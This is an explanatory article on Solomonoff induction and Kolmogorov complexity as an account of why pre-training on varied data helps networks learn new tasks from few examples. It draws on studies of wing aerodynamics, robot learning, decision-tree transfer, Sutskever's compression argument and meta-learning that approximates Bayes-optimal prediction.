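# Solomonoff Induction as an Explanation of Why Pre-training Helps Multi-task Learning

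## What are Solomonoff induction, pre-training and transfer?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts how a sequence will continue by averaging over every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving exponentially more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Pre-training means training a neural network to predict a large and varied body of data before using it for the intended tasks. A pre-trained network learns new tasks from far fewer examples than an untrained one. This makes pre-training useful for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks, either at once or one after another. One explanation is that pre-training on varied data pushes the network towards Solomonoff induction, which reuses whatever structure the tasks share.

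Pre-training can reduce the number of simulations needed in aircraft design. Engineers want to know how air will flow over a wing they are still shaping, and each simulation takes computing time. Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, pre-trained a network on nearly 30,000 simulated flows over wings of widely differing shapes. They then fine-tuned it (trained its weights further) on variants of one particular wing. With only tens of samples from that wing, the network predicted the surface flow with an error of about 0.5%. They estimate that the same network without pre-training would need roughly 10,000 samples to reach the same accuracy.

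The 10,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest set they fine-tuned on had 2,160 samples. The gain they measured directly is smaller but still large. With about 450 samples, the pre-trained network reached an error of 0.36%, which is 84.2% below that of the network trained from scratch (roughly 2.3%). With longer training, the from-scratch network's error levelled off around 1.7%. By their own estimate, pre-training used about three times as many simulations as training from scratch would need for one wing, so it saves simulations only for someone who plans to design several.

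### Log loss and the length of a code

Explaining the saving requires a measure of how well something predicts, and the usual one is log loss. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0. The losses over a whole string add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to the string.

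Two predictors process the string 01010101 one bit at a time. The first gives each bit probability 1/2, whatever came before, so its loss is 8 bits. The second gives the first bit probability 1/2, then gives probability 7/8 to a change from the previous bit and 1/8 to a repeat. It therefore gives the whole string probability 1/2 × (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.196, so its loss is about 2.35 bits.

Arithmetic coding turns these losses into codes. Sender and receiver use the same predictor to divide the interval from 0 to 1 among all the eight-bit strings, giving each string a stretch as wide as its probability. The sender then transmits enough binary digits to identify the right stretch. With the first predictor, every stretch is 1/256 wide and takes 8 digits to identify. With the second, the stretch for 01010101 is 0.196 wide, and 4 digits are always enough for a stretch of that width. The code is longer than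 the log loss of 2.35 because of rounding, which happens once per message rather than once per symbol. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, concludes that engineers who train a language model to lower its log loss on the next word-piece are training a compressor.

The second predictor does worse on some other strings, such as 00000000, where its loss is 1 + 7 × 3 = 22 bits and the first predictor's is 8. Probabilities sum to one, so a predictor that shortens the code for some strings must lengthen it for others, and someone has to choose which strings to favour.

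### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's decision was to favour the strings that short programs can produce. To measure the length of a program one needs a fixed language, and the theory uses a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

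In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for the random number has to contain the number itself. Using a different universal machine would change the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, though for short strings this constant can be large relative to the program's length.

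Conditional complexity, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as an extra input. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a source that repeats one long, complicated sequence. A full description of the source has to spell out the sequence once, but a program that is given one copy can be very short because it only has to repeat that copy. If x is unrelated to y, K(y|x) is about as large as K(y). The difference K(y) − K(y|x) measures how much x helps with y, which makes it a natural way to look for transfer between tasks.

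The universal prior M(x) brings in all the programs and not just the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if they lost any bits from the end. Tossing a coin for each bit produces a given n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). M(x) is therefore the probability that U prints something starting with x when coin tosses supply its input. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest programs dominate the sum, and M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)).

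*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that Solomonoff induction can make predictions because it assumes every *code* is equally probable, as if written by coin tosses. Random codes produce regular histories much more often than typing the histories themselves at random would. If every history were equally probable instead, the past would carry no information about the future.

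Prediction works by taking ratios: the probability that bit b comes after x is M(xb)/M(x). Suppose the data so far are 010101 and that just two programs fit them. (The lengths here are invented, and the real sum has infinitely many terms.)

- Program P, 10 bits long, prints 01 for ever.
- Program Q, 13 bits long, prints 01 three times and then prints 1 for ever.

P and Q agree on the first six bits but disagree about the seventh, where P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. P has weight 2^(−10) and Q has weight 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9 and 1 a probability of 1/9. If a 0 arrives, the predictor loses 0.17 bits and discards Q. If a 1 arrives, it loses 3.17 bits, discards P, and uses only Q from then on. The two losses differ by exactly 3 bits because Q is 3 bits longer than P.

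### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose that P produced the data. P contributes 2^(−10) to M(x) however long x gets, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−10), and the total log loss over the infinite sequence never exceeds 10 bits. Each time the predictor gives the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most ten times.

The argument carries over to sources with real randomness in them, such as a biased coin. Call the source μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M equals, up to a constant factor, a Bayesian mixture: an average over all computable sources in which each has a prior weight of 2 to the minus its complexity. The mixture therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, and its extra log loss compared with μ is at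 most K(μ) bits. Solomonoff's theorem states the same thing for the predictions themselves:

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( √M(a | x₍<ₜ₎) − √μ(a | x₍<ₜ₎) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

At each step t, we take the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol a, given the history x₍<ₜ₎. We square the difference between the two roots and add up the results over all symbols. The E averages over the histories that μ would produce, and the outer sum runs over all time steps. The right-hand side does not depend on time. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most 693, which is less than 0.0007 per prediction over a million predictions.

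This bound is strong in the long run but guarantees little about early predictions. It holds on average, not for every sequence. The error at each step is at most 2, so a predictor could be completely wrong for the first 346 steps of that 1,000-bit source without violating the bound. The bound therefore doesn't help someone with only a few dozen samples of a new wing, unless experience with other tasks lets a smaller, conditional complexity replace K(μ).

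### Why nobody can compute it

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, based on a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can do what Solomonoff's does. Suppose a computable predictor converged to the right answer on every computable sequence. We can then build a sequence from the empty string by running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable, because the procedure we used to build it is computable. But the predictor gives every bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, forever.

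Any working system can only approximate M, because computing M(x) exactly would require knowing whether each program will ever print x, and some programs keep running with no sign of whether they will. We can run more programs for longer and add each one's weight when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but we never learn how far away it still is. Predictions are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals, and a later estimate of a ratio can be worse than an earlier one.

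### Fine-tuning, in-context learning and joint training

After pre-training, the wing network was fine-tuned on new data, which changed its weights further. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, and the model adapts its answers to them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that such examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. The answers had to be in the model already, so the gain does not show whether examples teach a model a new task or help it to recognise one it already knows. Recognition is a less likely explanation for the results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026), where a model pre-trained on tables of numbers, with no training on robots, predicts a robot's actions from a few demonstrations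 in its input.

In joint training, engineers pool data from several tasks and train one model on all of it. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes an example in robot control. After pre-training, the developers combined all the demonstrations for a given setting to train one model for every task in that setting, which shows that engineers can use both methods together.

In-context learning is the closest of these to Solomonoff induction. The ideal predictor has a fixed prior and a growing history, much as a network learning in context has frozen weights and a growing input. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes two levels of learning. An outer process changes the weights across many tasks, and an inner one adapts to a single task through the network's memory state. Only the inner process is sample-efficient. According to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation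 via Sleep* (2026), language models need many orders of magnitude more data than humans during pre-training, but the gap is much smaller when they learn in context.

Transfer is an improvement on one task from learning on other data, and negative transfer is a decline. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) measures transfer by how much more data a model needs to reach a given loss when trained from scratch than when fine-tuned. The wing network's gain is at the high end on that sort of measure. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a study of simulated household robots, found that pre-training was worth about three times as many demonstrations. In materials science, *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) cites fine-tuned models that needed 2 to 20% of the data to match the accuracy of models trained from scratch, provided that the earlier training was relevant to the new material.

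The gain from pre-training can also disappear as the amount of task data grows. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a cheap robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. After 12 demonstrations, a pre-trained model succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, and a smaller model trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40. At 100 demonstrations, the from-scratch model succeeded in 37 of 40, while the pre-trained one had stalled near 70%. This isn't clear evidence of negative transfer, because the two models differ in design, Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed as the data grew, and the "from scratch" model's image encoder started with weights pre-trained on photographs. The fine-tuning method also matters. The same pre-trained model succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling adjusted a much smaller share of its weights.

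### The explanation in four premises

The argument from Solomonoff's ideal to a network that learns a new wing from a few dozen samples depends on four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. The ideal predictor transfers between tasks. After data from one task, a Solomonoff predictor has a smaller error to expect on a related task than it would have had without them. This is a question for mathematics.
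2. Training on diverse data approximates the ideal. As engineers lower a network's log loss on more and more varied data, its predictions move towards those of the Solomonoff mixture.
3. Real tasks share structure that short programs capture. This one is about the world and not about networks. If two wings had nothing in common that a short program could express, even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would have to learn the second from nothing.
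4. The approximation is close enough to matter. Sterkenburg objects that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of machine and of finite limits. So it is not enough that a network approximates the ideal in some sense or other. It has to come near enough, on a machine that nobody has rigged for the purpose, for the ideal's transfer to show up in the network's own errors.

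## Why would an ideal predictor learn a new task faster after seeing other tasks?

An ideal predictor learns a new task faster after seeing other tasks because it has already learned whatever they share with the new one. The proof starts from a rule about the lengths of programs.

### One program for twelve tasks

By the chain rule, the shortest program that outputs two strings is about as long as the shortest program for the first plus the shortest program that turns the first into the second:

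K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a term of order log K(x, y)

*Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) takes the rule from a 1970 paper by Zvonkin and Levin. Half of the rule is easy to see. We can run the shortest program for x and then the shortest program that turns x into y, so K(x, y) is at most the sum of their lengths, plus a few bits to mark where the first program ends. It is harder to show the other half, that no joint program is shorter than this sum by more than a logarithmic amount.

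Suppose twelve tasks each need a 1,050-bit program. In each program, 1,000 bits encode a component that all twelve share, such as the laws of airflow, and the other 50 bits describe the individual task, such as the shape of one wing. The 50-bit parts have nothing in common, and none of the programs can be shortened. A single program for all the tasks contains the shared component once instead of twelve times.

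| Number of tasks | Separate programs (bits) | One program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 11,550 | 1,550 |
| 12 | 12,600 | 1,600 |

Adding the twelfth task lengthens the single program by 50 bits, whereas a program for that task alone takes 1,050 bits. By the chain rule, the 50 bits are the conditional complexity of the twelfth task given the other eleven. That figure could be wrong by a small multiple of log₂ 1,600, which is about 11 bits, but not by hundreds of bits.

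The predictor's weights show the same thing. At the start, the right program for the twelfth task has a weight of 2^(−1,050). Data from the first eleven tasks rule out programs with the wrong component. Programs that continue with the right program for the twelfth task then hold about 2^(−50) of the remaining weight.

The chain rule also works in either order, so K(y) − K(y|x) is roughly equal to K(x) − K(x|y). Knowing either task therefore shortens the description of the other by about the same number of bits. This can be a very different fraction of each task, since 1,000 bits is about 95% of a 1,050-bit task but only 1% of a 100,000-bit task.

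### What the earlier data must contain

The predictor observes only the data that the eleven programs produced, not the programs themselves. The 50-bit figure for the twelfth task therefore holds only if those data determine the shared component, which means K(component | data) must be close to zero.

The predictor can't learn the whole component from too little data. If the data so far contains 600 bits of information, at least 400 bits of the component are still missing, and a task that uses the whole component takes at least 450 bits to learn. More data doesn't help with parts of the component that the data doesn't involve. Suppose 300 bits of the component describe shock waves, which form only at high speed. After a million low-speed simulations, the predictor still has to learn all 300 bits, so the first high-speed wing takes 350 bits to learn.

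On the other hand, it doesn't matter how hard the component is to extract, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. If the earlier data are a long text encrypted with a 128-bit key, a short program can recover the text by trying every key, so by this measure the data contain the text.

### Where the errors fall

Solomonoff's bound, K(μ) ln 2, limits the total expected error over the whole sequence. If we join the twelve tasks into one sequence, its source has a complexity of about 1,600 bits, so the total expected error is at most 1,109. But the bound would still hold if the predictor made almost no errors on the first eleven tasks and nearly all of them on the twelfth. To establish transfer, we need a bound on the errors the predictor makes after seeing the data x.

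Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, supply one. They start with a case where the original bound is absurdly loose. A source shows the same picture over and over, and each symbol is a whole picture of 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. If the picture is random, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. Their first theorem closes most of this gap:

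log₂ [ μ(y|x) / M(y|x) ] ≤ K(μ|x) + K(length of x) + constant

The left side is how much more log loss the universal predictor M has than the true source μ on the future data y, when both are conditioned on x. After one picture, K(μ|x) is close to zero, and the total number of errors shrinks to a constant.

The term for the length of x is needed to cover every possible past, including extremely unlikely ones. Suppose μ is a fair coin and the first million or so tosses all come up heads. M then gives heads a probability near 1 on the next toss, although the coin is still fair. If tails comes up, M loses about K(l) bits, where l is the number of tosses so far, while the true source loses one. For most values of l near a million, K(l) is between 20 and about 40 bits, give or take a constant. Chernov and colleagues prove that some such penalty is unavoidable. For any computable source that gives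 every string some probability, there is a computable past after which the expected error on the next symbol is at least about a third of K(l).

Their second theorem replaces the length with a measure of how freakish the past is. The randomness deficiency of x is

d(x) = log₂ [ M(x) / μ(x) ]

It is small when x looks like something μ would produce. For the million heads, μ(x) is 2^(−1,000,000) while M(x) is quite large, so the deficiency is nearly a million. The new bound is

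log₂ [ μ(y|x) / M(y|x) ] ≤ K\*(μ|x) + K(⌈d(x)⌉) + constant

where ⌈d(x)⌉ is the deficiency rounded up to a whole number. What enters the bound is the number of bits needed to *write down* the deficiency, and not the deficiency itself. Even a deficiency of a million therefore costs only a few dozen bits.

K\* is a stricter version of the conditional complexity K(μ|x), which can be too small to account for the predictor's loss. Suppose a source prints l zeros and then prints ones forever. After exactly l zeros, a very short program can reconstruct the source, because the missing number is the length of the past, so K(μ|x) is tiny. But the predictor cannot detect that the past has just reached length l, and it loses about K(l) bits on the first 1. K\* excludes this short program because it counts only programs that would give the same answer if the past were longer. K\* never increases as the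 past grows.

If the first eleven tasks have revealed the component, K\* for the twelfth is about 50 bits. For typical data in this example, the deficiency is between −1,600 and a small positive number, and takes about 20 bits to write down. The expected error on the twelfth task is then at most (50 + 20) ln 2 ≈ 49, compared with a bound of 1,050 ln 2 ≈ 728 for a predictor that has seen no other tasks. Both bounds leave out the machine-dependent constant, which could be larger than either.

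### Why unrelated data does little harm

A program can ignore its extra input, so K(y|x) is never more than a constant above K(y). The same idea gives a guarantee about predictions. Consider a predictor that behaves like M for the first l bits, then forgets everything and starts afresh. Describing it takes only the number l and a fixed piece of code, so the universal mixture gives it a weight of at least 2^(−K(l) − constant). It follows that

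−log₂ M(y|x) ≤ −log₂ M(y) + K(l) + constant

For any x, the ideal predictor's loss on y exceeds that of a predictor that never saw x by at most K(l) plus a constant. After a million bits of irrelevant data, this penalty is a few tens of bits, and it doesn't grow with the length of the new task. If the data carry a marker between tasks, the restarting predictor requires only the number of tasks so far, which takes about 7 bits to specify for eleven tasks. Chernov and colleagues use a more elaborate mixture of the same kind to prove their first theorem.

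So the ideal predictor does have negative transfer, but three conditions keep it very small. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, so no amount of misleading data can rule out starting afresh. The predictor also has unlimited memory, so learning one task never pushes out another, whereas a real network has a fixed number of weights and can lose far more. Finally, the new task has to be long enough that a few tens of bits don't matter. With only 30 bits of data on the new task, the penalty could cancel the whole benefit of that data.

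### Universal transfer learning

In practice, people who transfer knowledge between tasks want to know in advance which tasks are related. Mahmud and Ray (2007), in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose conditional complexity as the measure. They treat each hypothesis h as a program that gives the probability of each output for a given input. The relatedness of a new task h to an old one h′ is K(h|h′), and a smaller value means a closer relation. (A later variant, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), measures programs that reach a given level of performance on a task.)

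For a Bayesian, any method of transfer amounts to a choice of prior W(h|t) for the new task, where t is the list of tasks learned so far. Mahmud and Ray choose 2^(−K(h|t)). The expected total squared error is then at most K(h|t) ln 2, and for every computable prior W,

K(h|t) ln 2 ≤ −ln W(h|t) + c

The right-hand side without c is the error bound for someone who uses W. The constant c depends on the length of the shortest program for W, so any transfer method with a short description can improve on theirs by only a small constant. Since K(h|t) is also at most K(h) plus a constant, their prior is never much worse than one that ignores the old tasks. They conclude that sequential transfer is "always justified", and note that most researchers in the field believed transfer from unrelated tasks does harm.

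The ordinary prior 2^(−K(h)), however, can be much worse than a transfer prior, because the constant in that comparison depends on K(t), which grows with every task learned. In the twelve-task example, the figures are 1,050 bits for the ordinary prior and 50 bits for the transfer prior.

These results are weaker than they sound, and Mahmud and Ray themselves say that the results are not technically deep. The theorem assumes that the learner already has the correct programs for the old tasks, whereas a real learner has only data and what it has inferred from them. The theorem also compares upper bounds, and a method with a smaller upper bound can still do worse on a particular task. In an earlier version of the paper, Mahmud and Ray wrote that parallel transfer, in which several tasks are learned at once, "cannot be said to be always justified", unlike sequential transfer. In the published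 version, they say only that similar results hold under an appropriate interpretation. *On universal transfer learning* (Mahmud, 2009) develops the theory at length and addresses a concern the theory raises about what the complexity of a probability distribution means.

Mahmud and Ray also tested an approximation on real data. Their hypotheses were decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. They replaced K(h|h′) with the number of nodes in the new tree minus the number that overlap with the old tree, counting from the root. Their data came from eight public databases on unrelated subjects. They learned trees from 80% of one database, then used those trees as prior knowledge when learning from only 20% of another. They ran twelve such transfers, three to each of four target databases, and averaged each error rate over ten runs.

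| Target database | Error with 20% of the data | With 20% and transfer | With 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli | 20.6% | 9.7–11.3% | 9.8% |
| Australian credit | 23.2% | 15.2–15.5% | 16.6% |
| Mushrooms | 13.8% | 3.9–4.6% | 0.8% |
| Breast cancer | 10.3% | 7.8–8.3% | 5.6% |

Transfer helped in all twelve cases, cutting the error by 19% to 72%. But the databases probably shared no knowledge, so this may not be strong support for the theory.

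The overlap between two trees counts shared positions and ignores the questions at them, so only a tree's size and shape carry over. A prior that merely allowed larger trees might have done as well, but Mahmud and Ray don't report that comparison. The gains are consistent with this, since yeast, the database closest in subject to E. coli, helped it least (11.3% error, against 10.2% with German credit records and 9.7% with breast cancer), although differences this small could be chance.

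### Training sequences

*Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (Özkural, 2018) summarises Solomonoff's own proposal for learning tasks in sequence. The system keeps a probability distribution over possible solutions to guide its search. After each problem, it revises this distribution, treating the revision as another induction problem of the kind it can already solve.

The search method is a form of Levin search, which runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to its probability. If a solution takes t steps to run and has probability P, the search finds it after between t/P and 2t/P steps. Solomonoff called t/P the conceptual jump size. Since P is 2^(-L) for a program L bits long, each extra bit doubles the search time for a given t.

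A good teacher can save a great deal of time by choosing the order of problems. The solution to a task 40 bits beyond what the system knows takes about a trillion times as long to find as to run. If the teacher inserts three intermediate tasks, each 10 bits beyond the last, with the final task 10 bits beyond the third, the four searches together take about 4 × 2^10 = 4,096 times the running time. The system learns 40 bits either way. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would gain nothing from the intermediate tasks as such, because it has unlimited time.

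Özkural bounds the time for a whole training sequence by adding up the bounds for its tasks:

total time ≤ Σ t(πᵢ) × 2^(K(μᵢ) + 1)

Here πᵢ is the shortest program for the i-th task, μᵢ. With perfect transfer, K(μᵢ) is replaced by the complexity of μᵢ given all the earlier tasks. Özkural assumes an oracle that carries out the transfer with a fixed amount of computation, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Özkural then asks what kinds of task sequence would make transfer worthwhile.

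- If every task is a random program of m bits, the tasks share nothing. Transfer saves nothing, and each search can take 2^(m+1) times the running time.
- If tasks are independent but short programs are much more common than long ones, many tasks are feasible, still without any transfer.
- If each task combines sub-programs from a common library, the learner pays for the library once. This is the twelve-task example in another form. Özkural's formula also charges for the choice of sub-programs only once, but each new task needs its own choice, so the cost per task should level off and not fall to zero.
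- If each task is a small mutation of the one before, the learner pays only for the mutation. By Özkural's figures this is between 14 and about 1,000 bits, depending on how common large mutations are.

Özkural argues that nature resembles the last two, and cites the power laws found in gene families and gene activity. This is evidence about genomes, and the mathematics cannot show whether the tasks people give to networks are built in the same way. Levin doubts that Levin search could solve any realistic problem.

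### Compressing two datasets together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought this line of thought to a wide audience with *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He began by noting that when a network learns from labelled examples, a short proof guarantees that it will do well on new ones if it fits the training data, has few enough degrees of freedom, and is tested on data from the same source. There is no comparable guarantee for unlabelled data, and it isn't obvious why training a network to predict the next word should help it with a different task.

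Sutskever's answer is to imagine compressing two files, X and Y, where X is the unlabelled data and Y is the task we care about. A good compressor C should do at least as well on the two files joined together as on each one separately:

C(X joined to Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

The difference between the two sides is the structure that the compressor found in both files. A better compressor finds more of it. The best possible result for Y is K(Y|X), because for any computable compressor C,

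K(Y|X) ≤ |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + constant

The shortest program can always include C's code and run it. Sutskever puts this in terms of regret. Someone who uses the ideal compressor knows that nobody else could have extracted much more from X, though there is nothing to extract if X is random noise.

Networks could not, at least at the time of the talk, take a whole dataset as input, as K(Y|X) requires. Sutskever therefore proposes compressing X and Y jointly, which by the chain rule is nearly as good. Joint compression is also close to what engineers already do, since adding a dataset to the training data adds terms to the total log loss. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post on the talk, points out in a December 2025 note that the argument does not need K(Y|X). We can treat X and Y as a single history and apply Solomonoff induction to it. Sutskever's argument is then the twelve-task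 argument with two tasks.

### From the ideal compressor to a network

The last step of Sutskever's argument is that training a large network is a search over programs, so larger networks get closer to the ideal compressor. He said one can see this "if you squint hard enough". The inequality above does not support this step. It guarantees that the ideal does nearly as well as any network, but it does not limit how much worse a network can do than the ideal.

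Wan describes how a network can compress data without its weights being included in the compressed file, which matters because the weights can take up more space than the data. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network to encode the next word-piece, then trains the network on it. The receiver decodes the word-piece and makes the same update. The length of the file is close to the total log loss on data the network had not yet seen. If the sender and receiver have already processed X, the further losses on Y add up to the length of a code for Y given X, so we can measure a network's transfer in bits, the same unit as K(Y|X).

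Wan concludes that pre-training approximates an upper bound on complexity. This is true, but an ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound. Transfer requires a tight bound on the complexity of Y given X, which a nearly optimal joint code may not provide. Suppose X takes a trillion bits to encode and Y takes 100,000, or one ten-millionth of the total. A compressor could come within a millionth of the best joint length without finding anything in X that helps with Y. The chain rule excludes this for the ideal compressor, because its joint code is as short as possible to within a logarithmic term. Compressing X well does not give a network the same guarantee.

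The ideal predictor also considers every program, while training adjusts one set of weights a little at a time. In the discussion after the talk, Sutskever agreed that the order of the data matters for networks but makes no real difference to Kolmogorov complexity. He attributed this to gradient descent being a weak search procedure, and said that the analogy clearly does not apply everywhere. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) describes a related problem, in which two tasks can be close by most measures of distance but a network trained on one may be unable to learn the other.

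As evidence, Sutskever offered iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better a version of iGPT predicted pixels, the more accurately a simple classifier could sort images using the network's internal activity. He chose images because, as he admitted, one can explain much of what text models do without mentioning compression. But larger versions of iGPT were better at both prediction and classification, so the result doesn't separate the effect of compression from other effects of size. iGPT also fell short of the best unsupervised methods of its day on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is hard to reconcile with networks that have almost no regret.

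Some of the gap between the ideal predictor and real language models may be impossible to close. Li, in *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, accepts the hypothesis that language models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but lists limits that the ideal ignores: the size of the model, functions that a transformer (the design behind most language models) cannot represent, and simple programs that no efficient method can learn. An example of the last is reversing a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A short program can do this by trying every possible input, so the ideal predictor would learn the task from a modest number of examples, while a network given the same examples would need a shortcut that cryptographers believe does not exist.

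## How does training on many tasks push a neural network towards Bayesian prediction?

Training on many tasks pushes a network towards Bayesian prediction because a Bayesian mixture has the lowest average log loss of any predictor on a random mix of tasks. Lowering the network's loss therefore moves its predictions towards the mixture's, a step that Sutskever's argument lacked.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) makes the argument for what it calls memory-based meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning to learn, and the memory is whatever a network carries forward from earlier in a sequence.

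### The training procedure

A task here is any source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task τ at random from the task distribution ψ.
2. Draw a sequence x from that task.
3. Have the network predict each symbol of x from the symbols before it, and add up the log loss.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, then go back to step 1.

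The network receives no label identifying the task. When it predicts the flips of a coin, for example, the only evidence of the coin's bias is the flips so far. The weights are the same for every task and stay fixed within a sequence, so the network can adapt to the current task only through its activations, the numbers it computes from its input.

The network needs a memory to match the Bayesian mixture over tasks. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that a model whose predictions ignore the history cannot in general match this mixture, even if it can represent every individual task perfectly. For example, if the tasks are coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best such a model can do is predict heads with probability 1/2 on every flip.

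### Why the mixture has the lowest loss

Someone who sees the sequences but not the tasks sees draws from the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x), summed over the tasks

where τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x. Let ρ(x) be the probability that some predictor gives to x. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

E[ −log₂ ρ(x) ] = E[ −log₂ ξ(x) ] + E[ log₂ ( ξ(x)/ρ(x) ) ]

The first part is the entropy of the mixture, and no change to the predictor affects it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the predictor. To see that it is never negative, we use the fact that log₂ z ≤ (z − 1)/ln 2 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = ρ(x)/ξ(x) and averaging over draws from ξ gives

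E[ log₂ ( ρ(x)/ξ(x) ) ] ≤ ( Σ ρ(x) − 1 ) / ln 2 ≤ 0

because the probabilities ρ(x) add up to at most 1. Flipping the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence. The mixture is therefore the one best predictor.

Its prediction for the next symbol a is

ξ(a | x) = Σ ψ(τ | x) τ(a | x), where ψ(τ | x) = ψ(τ) τ(x) / ξ(x)

The second formula is Bayes' rule. The task distribution is the prior, and each task gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the sequence so far. A network at the optimum makes the same predictions in a single pass, without going through the tasks one by one. This is called amortised inference, because the heavy computation is done during training.

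### Seven heads in ten flips

Suppose the coins' biases are uniform between 0 and 1. The mixture gives a particular sequence of h heads and t tails the probability

∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!

For seven heads and three tails this is 7! 3!/11!, and with one more head it is 8! 3!/12!. Dividing the second by the first gives 8/12, so a network at the optimum must assign a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next flip.

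The number also comes more directly from the training data, where two thirds of the sequences that begin with seven heads in ten flips continue with a head. To minimize its log loss on those sequences, a network has to match that frequency. If it predicted 0.7 instead, the share of heads in the first ten flips, its average loss on the next flip would be 0.004 bits higher. If it also predicted the observed share after a single head, it would give heads a probability of 1, and its loss would be infinite in the third of cases where tails comes next.

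A different set of training coins gives a different answer from the same ten flips.

| Biases of the training coins | Heads, before any flips | After 7 heads in 10 | After 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Mostly close to 0 or 1 | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Mostly favouring tails | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.670 |

The second and third rows use the Beta(½, ½) and Beta(1, 5) distributions. After ten flips, the choice of training coins still makes a large difference, but after a hundred it makes very little. Pre-training matters most when data on the new task are scarce, which is also when engineers report the largest gains from it.

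### Tests against exact answers

The proof describes the best possible predictor, but a real network might fall well short of it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a network can reach it only if some setting of the weights represents the mixture (realizability) and training finds that setting (convergence). Researchers have checked both conditions on tasks simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian answer.

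In the earliest of these tests, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, networks that update a memory state at every step, on fourteen kinds of task, each lasting 20 steps. Ten were prediction tasks, including all three sets of coins in the table. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which a player chooses between two levers with unknown payouts and has to balance trying both against pulling the one that looks better. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian predictions, and on the bandits they earned almost the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal player. Separate training runs started out differently and converged on the same behaviour. The networks needed 10 million training steps to reach a rule for coins that fits on one line, so they learn quickly about each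 new coin only after training on a large amount of earlier data.

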